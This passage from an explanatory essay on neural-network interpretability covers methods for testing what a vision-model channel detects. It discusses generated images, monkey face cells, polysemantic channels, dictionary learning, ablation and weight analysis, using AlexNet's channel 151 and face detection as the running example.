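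Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates several others. One extracts features from a model's activations and identifies those typical of each category of text. Another explains a chosen feature, and the system then tests and refines the explanation.

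Running more experiments doesn't help if they all test the same prediction. An agent that guesses "face" and then generates a hundred different faces has tested only the hit rate. It could learn more from a hundred pictures by first listing rival explanations and making a table like the one above.

### Generated images as stand-ins for photographs

An image generator can produce pictures that are hard to find, such as a face without eyes in ordinary surroundings. MAIA, Ji and colleagues, and Bouanani and colleagues all rely on generated pictures. But a channel might respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs of the same things.

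Sen Sarma and colleagues tested this with their 793 photographs. For each one, they generated one picture from a text prompt listing the scene and its objects, and another from the photograph and a prompt. Compared with the original photographs, average activation was lower on the text-only pictures for 42 of the 64 units, and lower on the photograph-based pictures for 53. When a unit's label matched an object in the scene, the original photograph activated the unit more than the text-only picture in 66% of cases, and more than the photograph-based picture in 74%.

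Lower image quality could explain part of this. Moderately blurring the real photographs lowered the average activation of 37 of the 64 units, while JPEG compression lowered it for only 12. Generation therefore had a larger effect than either kind of damage, though the pictures made from photographs were sometimes visibly distorted.

The most dramatic result is less convincing. Photographs averaged 0.80 strong responses each, which fell to 0.06 on pictures generated from text and 0.16 on pictures generated from the photographs. The photograph had the higher count in every pair where the counts differed, but the generated picture could not have had a higher count, because the researchers counted only units that had already responded strongly to the photograph. The 0.48 that remained after JPEG compression is a better baseline than 0.80.

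With a different network, dataset and generator, 34 and 31 of the 64 units had a lower average activation for generated pictures than for photographs. We would expect about half if generated pictures were equally likely to raise or lower a unit's average. For units whose label matched an object, photographs still produced the higher activation in 69% and 57% of cases. The effect therefore seems real for the units that matter most in testing a label, but its size varies. These units were all near the output, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a convolutional layer such as conv5.

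If channel 151 doesn't activate on a generated face, we shouldn't conclude that it doesn't detect faces. Comparing generated pictures with each other is safer, for example faces and hands from the same generator in the same style. We should also check that each picture matches its prompt. We can use generated pictures to narrow down the explanations and photographs to test those that remain.

Comparing labels, as Bouanani and colleagues do, is also safer than using absolute scores, because the generator's faults affect every label. However, they may affect some labels more than others. If a generator draws spider webs better than spiders, the comparison unfairly favours "spider web".

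### Face cells in monkeys

Neuroscientists have been choosing pictures to test face cells for decades. In *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) used brain scans of two macaques to find the largest region that responded more to faces than to objects. They then recorded from single neurons there while the monkeys looked at pictures of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% strongly preferred faces.

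The hands in this set test whether the channel responds to skin, and the round fruits test whether it responds to round shapes, so the result is much better evidence than a response to portraits alone. But some rival explanations become apparent only in pictures that combine several things, such as those in which Arcaro and colleagues placed objects above a body.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for 'face cells' is not face-specific*, studied the weaker responses by recording from sites in and around the face regions of macaques while showing the animals hundreds of objects that were not faces. A site's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain this relationship. Features from artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general explained it better than features from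 networks trained only on faces.

Vinken and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to combinations of general visual properties that faces happen to have to a high degree. On this view, a cell can prefer faces to everything else without detecting anything found only in faces. Such a cell would fail the tests for skin colour and round shapes in our table, but "faces" would not fully describe what it detects.

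We could test channel 151 in a similar way by recording its exact activation on hundreds of pictures without faces, not just whether it responds. If its weak responses to clocks, gloves and teapots predicted which faces activate it most, the channel would probably detect something more general than faces. If not, we would have more reason to call it a face detector.

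## Channels with several meanings, and whether the network uses them

In the table of predictions for channel 151, we assumed that one of the five explanations was right. But a channel can detect two unrelated things, as channel 2 seems to do with dog faces and flowers, and then any label that names only one thing is wrong or incomplete. Even when we have the right label, we still don't know whether the network's output depends on the channel.

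### Several features in one channel

Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Such a channel is easy to confuse with one that detects a single property nobody has thought of. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an explainer on the website LessWrong, discusses a neuron that responds to cats and cars. If the neuron detected something they share, such as sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers have tested this experimentally and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars.

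We could test channel 2 in the same way. A dog's nose and the middle of a sunflower are both dark spots with something lighter around them, so the channel may detect just that pattern. To check, we could run the network on images of buttons and dartboards, which have the same pattern. If the channel didn't activate on them, we would have more reason to call it polysemantic.

The leading explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels. Each feature is then a pattern of activations over several channels. Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, and the network has to tell dogs, flowers and buses apart. Three units in the next layer each combine A and B using their own weights and bias, then apply a rectifier.

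| Image | A | B | Dog unit: 2A − B − 2 | Flower unit: 2B − A − 2 | Bus unit: A + B − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and flower | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Channel A responds to all three things, so no single label fits it, but the next layer still identifies each one correctly when it appears alone. In the last row, however, a dog next to a flower activates the bus unit more strongly than a bus does. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely appear together.

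A channel can be polysemantic without superposition. If we removed the buses from the example, A and B would still each respond to both dogs and flowers, even though the layer would have enough channels to give each feature its own.

### Labels for the whole range of activation

If a channel has a second meaning, it may show up only at lower activations, which most labelling methods ignore. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much these lower activations matter. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn, ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and recorded how accuracy and loss (a measure of error that accounts for confidence) changed on each image. They then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation, from highest to lowest, and added up the changes in that order.

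| Images included | Share of a channel's total effect, average over all layers | Last block of layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Strongest 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Strongest 1,000 | 10% | 14% |
| Strongest 5,000 | 31% | 39% |
| Strongest 25,000 | 77% | 85% |

The strongest 100 images each matter about 7.6 times as much as an average image, but together they account for only 1.5% of the effect because there are so few of them. A label based on them could be correct and still leave out most of what the channel does.

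The total counts helpful and harmful changes alike, and many tiny shifts in confidence can add up to a large share. The table therefore doesn't show that the weaker activations have a clear meaning of their own, but for some channels they do. Channel 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the images with the strongest activations miss the dogs. Channel 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so "bird" covers most of its range.

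One way to describe such channels is to give each range its own label. Oikarinen and Weng discuss a method by Rosa and colleagues (2023) that splits a channel's range into five parts and finds a logical formula, such as "cat or dog", for each. They object that the result, with 15 concepts per channel, is hard to understand. Their own method, Linear Explanations, describes a channel as a weighted sum of concepts. With invented weights, the description of channel 136 might be

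activation ≈ 5 × P(snow) + 2 × P(dog)

where P(snow) is the probability that the image shows snow, as estimated by a person or a program. The formula predicts 5 for an empty ski slope, 2 for a dog on a carpet and 7 for a husky in the snow. It makes predictions for every image, so it is easier to refute than the label "snow".

A program chose up to ten concepts per channel, and the researchers used these concepts to predict the channel's activations on new images, then compared the predictions with the actual activations. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best method that gives each channel one label. Versions of SigLIP both chose the concepts and made the predictions, which may have favoured the method, but it also came first when a different type of model made the predictions.

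In a much harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a channel's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the predictions did no better than using the channel's average activation for every image. Linear Explanations scored 0.07, and the older methods about 0.02, so even the best method's descriptions capture very little of what a channel contributes to the output.

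### Channels that respond to what is missing

A channel can also depend on things that are absent from all its strongest images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a channel encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the activation. This happens when a channel has a negative weight for one feature and gets a positive input from another. For example, a channel that helps the network recognise Irish setters might compute

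max(0, 3 × setter − 2 × spaniel)

where "setter" and "spaniel" are 1 if the image shows the snout of that breed, and 0 otherwise. The activation is 3 for a setter alone and 1 for a setter next to a spaniel. It is 0 both for a spaniel alone and for an empty room, although the sum before the rectifier is −2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The channel's top images would all show setters without spaniels, and nobody could tell from them that spaniels matter.

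To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activate each channel in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The table shows the averages for two convolutional networks.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
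| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches lowered the activation by about 10%, while the least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Some drop was likely, because the researchers had chosen the least activating patches for their low values. But the images still contained nearly everything that had activated the channel, and a patch in the corner cancelled most of the response. In a vision transformer, the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

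These patches often showed parts of closely related classes. For example, one ResNet-50 channel that helps identify Border Collies responds less when the image contains features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

The absence of a feature can also affect the network's final answer. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them, because it used the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Discouraging the network from using either the presence or the absence of the patch raised the figure to 43%.

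If microphones suppressed channel 151, it would fail to respond to many singers' faces, and its top nine images would not show why. The activation map wouldn't help either, since it shows every negative sum as black. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the images that produce the lowest sums before the rectifier, or using feature visualisation to generate images that minimise the sum. Linear Explanations can't find these effects in networks with rectifiers, because it uses the activations after the rectifier removes negative values.

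### Replacing channels with learned features

If the features are patterns over several channels, it may be better to look for the patterns than to label the channels. Dictionary learning does this by finding a list of patterns, the dictionary, whose weighted sums reproduce a layer's activations. In our example with channels A and B, the dictionary would contain (2, 1) for dogs, (1, 2) for flowers and (2, 2) for buses. The activations (3, 3) could then be the dog pattern plus the flower pattern, or 1.5 times the bus pattern. Both fit exactly, so the method needs an extra rule to choose between them, such as a preference for using few patterns. That rule would choose the bus pattern here, which would be wrong if the image showed a dog and a flower.

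In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand such features better than channels. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. They used 80 channels from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a dictionary of ten patterns from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest.

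The participants did the same kind of task as in Borowski and colleagues' study, with nine strongly activating images and nine contrasting ones for each channel or dictionary feature.

| Experiment | Dictionary features | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with similar categories on both sides | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with similar categories on both sides | 81.5% | 77.1% |

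The second and third experiments tried to correct a flaw in the first. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly by picking the image without a monkey, even if they don't know what the channel detects. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories, though they say this only partly solved the problem.

In the second experiment, after correcting for lucky guesses, participants knew the answer in about 70% of trials for dictionary features and 52% for channels. The gap grew in deeper layers. The network's outputs were also at least as sensitive to the dictionary features as to the channels, so the features weren't easier to understand merely because the network ignored them.

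But the task measures only whether the strongest images have something visible in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of channels can also pass such a test. If nine images all show faces, we still can't tell from them whether the channel or dictionary feature detects faces or only skin, eyes or shoulders.

Much recent work instead uses sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, using only a few for each image. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies the method to the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and reports that at least some of the channels that nobody could interpret help to represent interpretable features.

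Colin and colleagues preferred non-negative matrix factorisation, which uses only positive patterns and amounts, to sparse autoencoders. They argue that sparse autoencoders can learn patterns with negative values, which can't occur after a rectifier. They also say that the results of sparse autoencoders are sensitive to training settings, citing *Archetypal SAE*, 2025 work by Fel and colleagues on large vision models.

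Because of this sensitivity, a "face feature" from one autoencoder may have no exact counterpart in another, whereas channel 151 has the same weights for everyone who downloads the network. Someone also has to label the learned features, usually from a few strong examples, so they need the same tests on random and contrastive images as channels do, although they may be more likely to pass them with a single label.

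### Switching a channel off

Of the tests so far, only Oikarinen and Weng's shows whether the network uses a channel. Ablation also tests this, by setting the channel to zero for every image and measuring how the network's answers change. Activation editing is more general because it can set the channel to any value. For example, we could copy channel 151's map from a portrait into the calculation for a picture of an empty street and see which labels' scores rise. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) edited sets of units this way in image-generating networks and used similar methods on classifiers.

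Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units to test whether those with a high class selectivity index matter more than others. They found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's overall accuracy fell without it. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, which would also be a reason not to spend much time on channel 151.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effect. They repeated the experiment on several networks, including an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and measured the drop in accuracy for each class. Removing that AlexNet's conv5 channel 115, which responds to beds, reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

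A 23-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. A channel that is vital for two or three classes therefore looks unimportant in the overall figure, while a less selective channel that makes a small difference to every class looks important. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-affected class. So the two studies agree on the measurements, and Morcos and colleagues' finding doesn't show that selective channels are useless.

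For more than half of the conv5 channels, ablating the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The worst of 365 classes will always show some loss by chance, but each class had 200 test images, so a 10-point drop means 20 more mistakes. Halving a class's accuracy by chance would be unlikely. The affected classes also made sense. Ablating a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy most on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

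However, the network may still use a channel even if ablating it has little effect. Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a particular class. Removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. Several channels contribute to each class, and some may make up for the loss of another. Xu and colleagues found four face-selective channels in their AlexNet's conv5, so we should ablate such channels together as well as singly.

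The replacement value matters too. If a channel is almost never zero, setting it to zero puts the network in an unusual state, which may cause part of the damage. Replacing the channel's values with its average activation is then a better test. This is less of a problem in conv5, because about 90% of the values there are already zero.

### Reading the weights

Ablation shows that a channel matters but not how it works. To find out how, we can look at its weights, which *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares to the instructions of a compiled computer program. The incoming weights determine what excites and suppresses the channel, and the outgoing weights determine what it excites and suppresses in the next layer.

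*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study of this kind, examines ten channels in InceptionV1's layer 3b, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. The researchers make four claims: curves cause the response and don't merely accompany its cause; the channels respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no important second meaning; and together they cover all angles.

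Many of the images that most strongly activate channel 379, one of these channels, show clocks. To find out whether it detects clocks or curves, the researchers used its incoming weights. Multiplying a lower channel's activation by its weight gives exactly what that channel adds to the sum before the rectifier, so an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 2. The researchers then generated a picture of the features that contributed most, and it showed the curved outlines.

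Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are very rare, and most images he classified as curves seemed to produce little or no response. Cammarata and colleagues think labelling errors are at least partly responsible, so they published no figures for precision and hit rate. Instead, they estimate that clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's average activation, and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. By this measure, the label "curves" could leave out nearly half of the channel's output.

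The tests with drawings are more convincing. They varied the angle and radius of artificial curves and produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. They also used drawings of sharp corners, and the response grew as the corners were gradually rounded into curves. This is a good contrastive test, because a channel that detected any line at the right angle wouldn't show that increase. Very small changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations, so the channels are less reliable than the smooth curves in the drawings might suggest.

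In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues used what they had learned from the trained network to set the weights of another network by hand. Its curve channels responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did over a range of angles and radii. This is stronger evidence that they understood the channels than a label that fits, because someone who had misunderstood how the channels work probably could not have rebuilt them.

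The researchers expected to study the ten channels in a week, but it took months, even though curves are easy to draw and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels to trace every step. For channel 151, we would first have to understand the 192 maps its filter takes as input, and the layers below those. Its outgoing weights would be even harder to understand, because its map has 6 × 6 values after pooling, each connected to all 4,096 units of the next layer, which makes 147,456 weights.

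If we set all of those weights to zero, channel 151 would respond to every picture exactly as before, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. But the network would no longer use it, so ablating it would not change the output. Even perfect evidence that a channel responds to faces therefore can't establish that the network uses it for faces.

A drop in accuracy after ablating channel 151 wouldn't be enough to show that the network uses it for human faces either. The channel also responds to animals, so the network might use it mainly to recognise cats and lions. A better test is to compare images with the same label, such as accordions with and without a player's face in the picture. If ablating channel 151 lowers accuracy more on the pictures with a face than on those without, and ablating other channels doesn't, the network probably uses it for human faces. Yang and colleagues have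 already marked the human faces in all the ImageNet challenge images, so this test would need no new labels.
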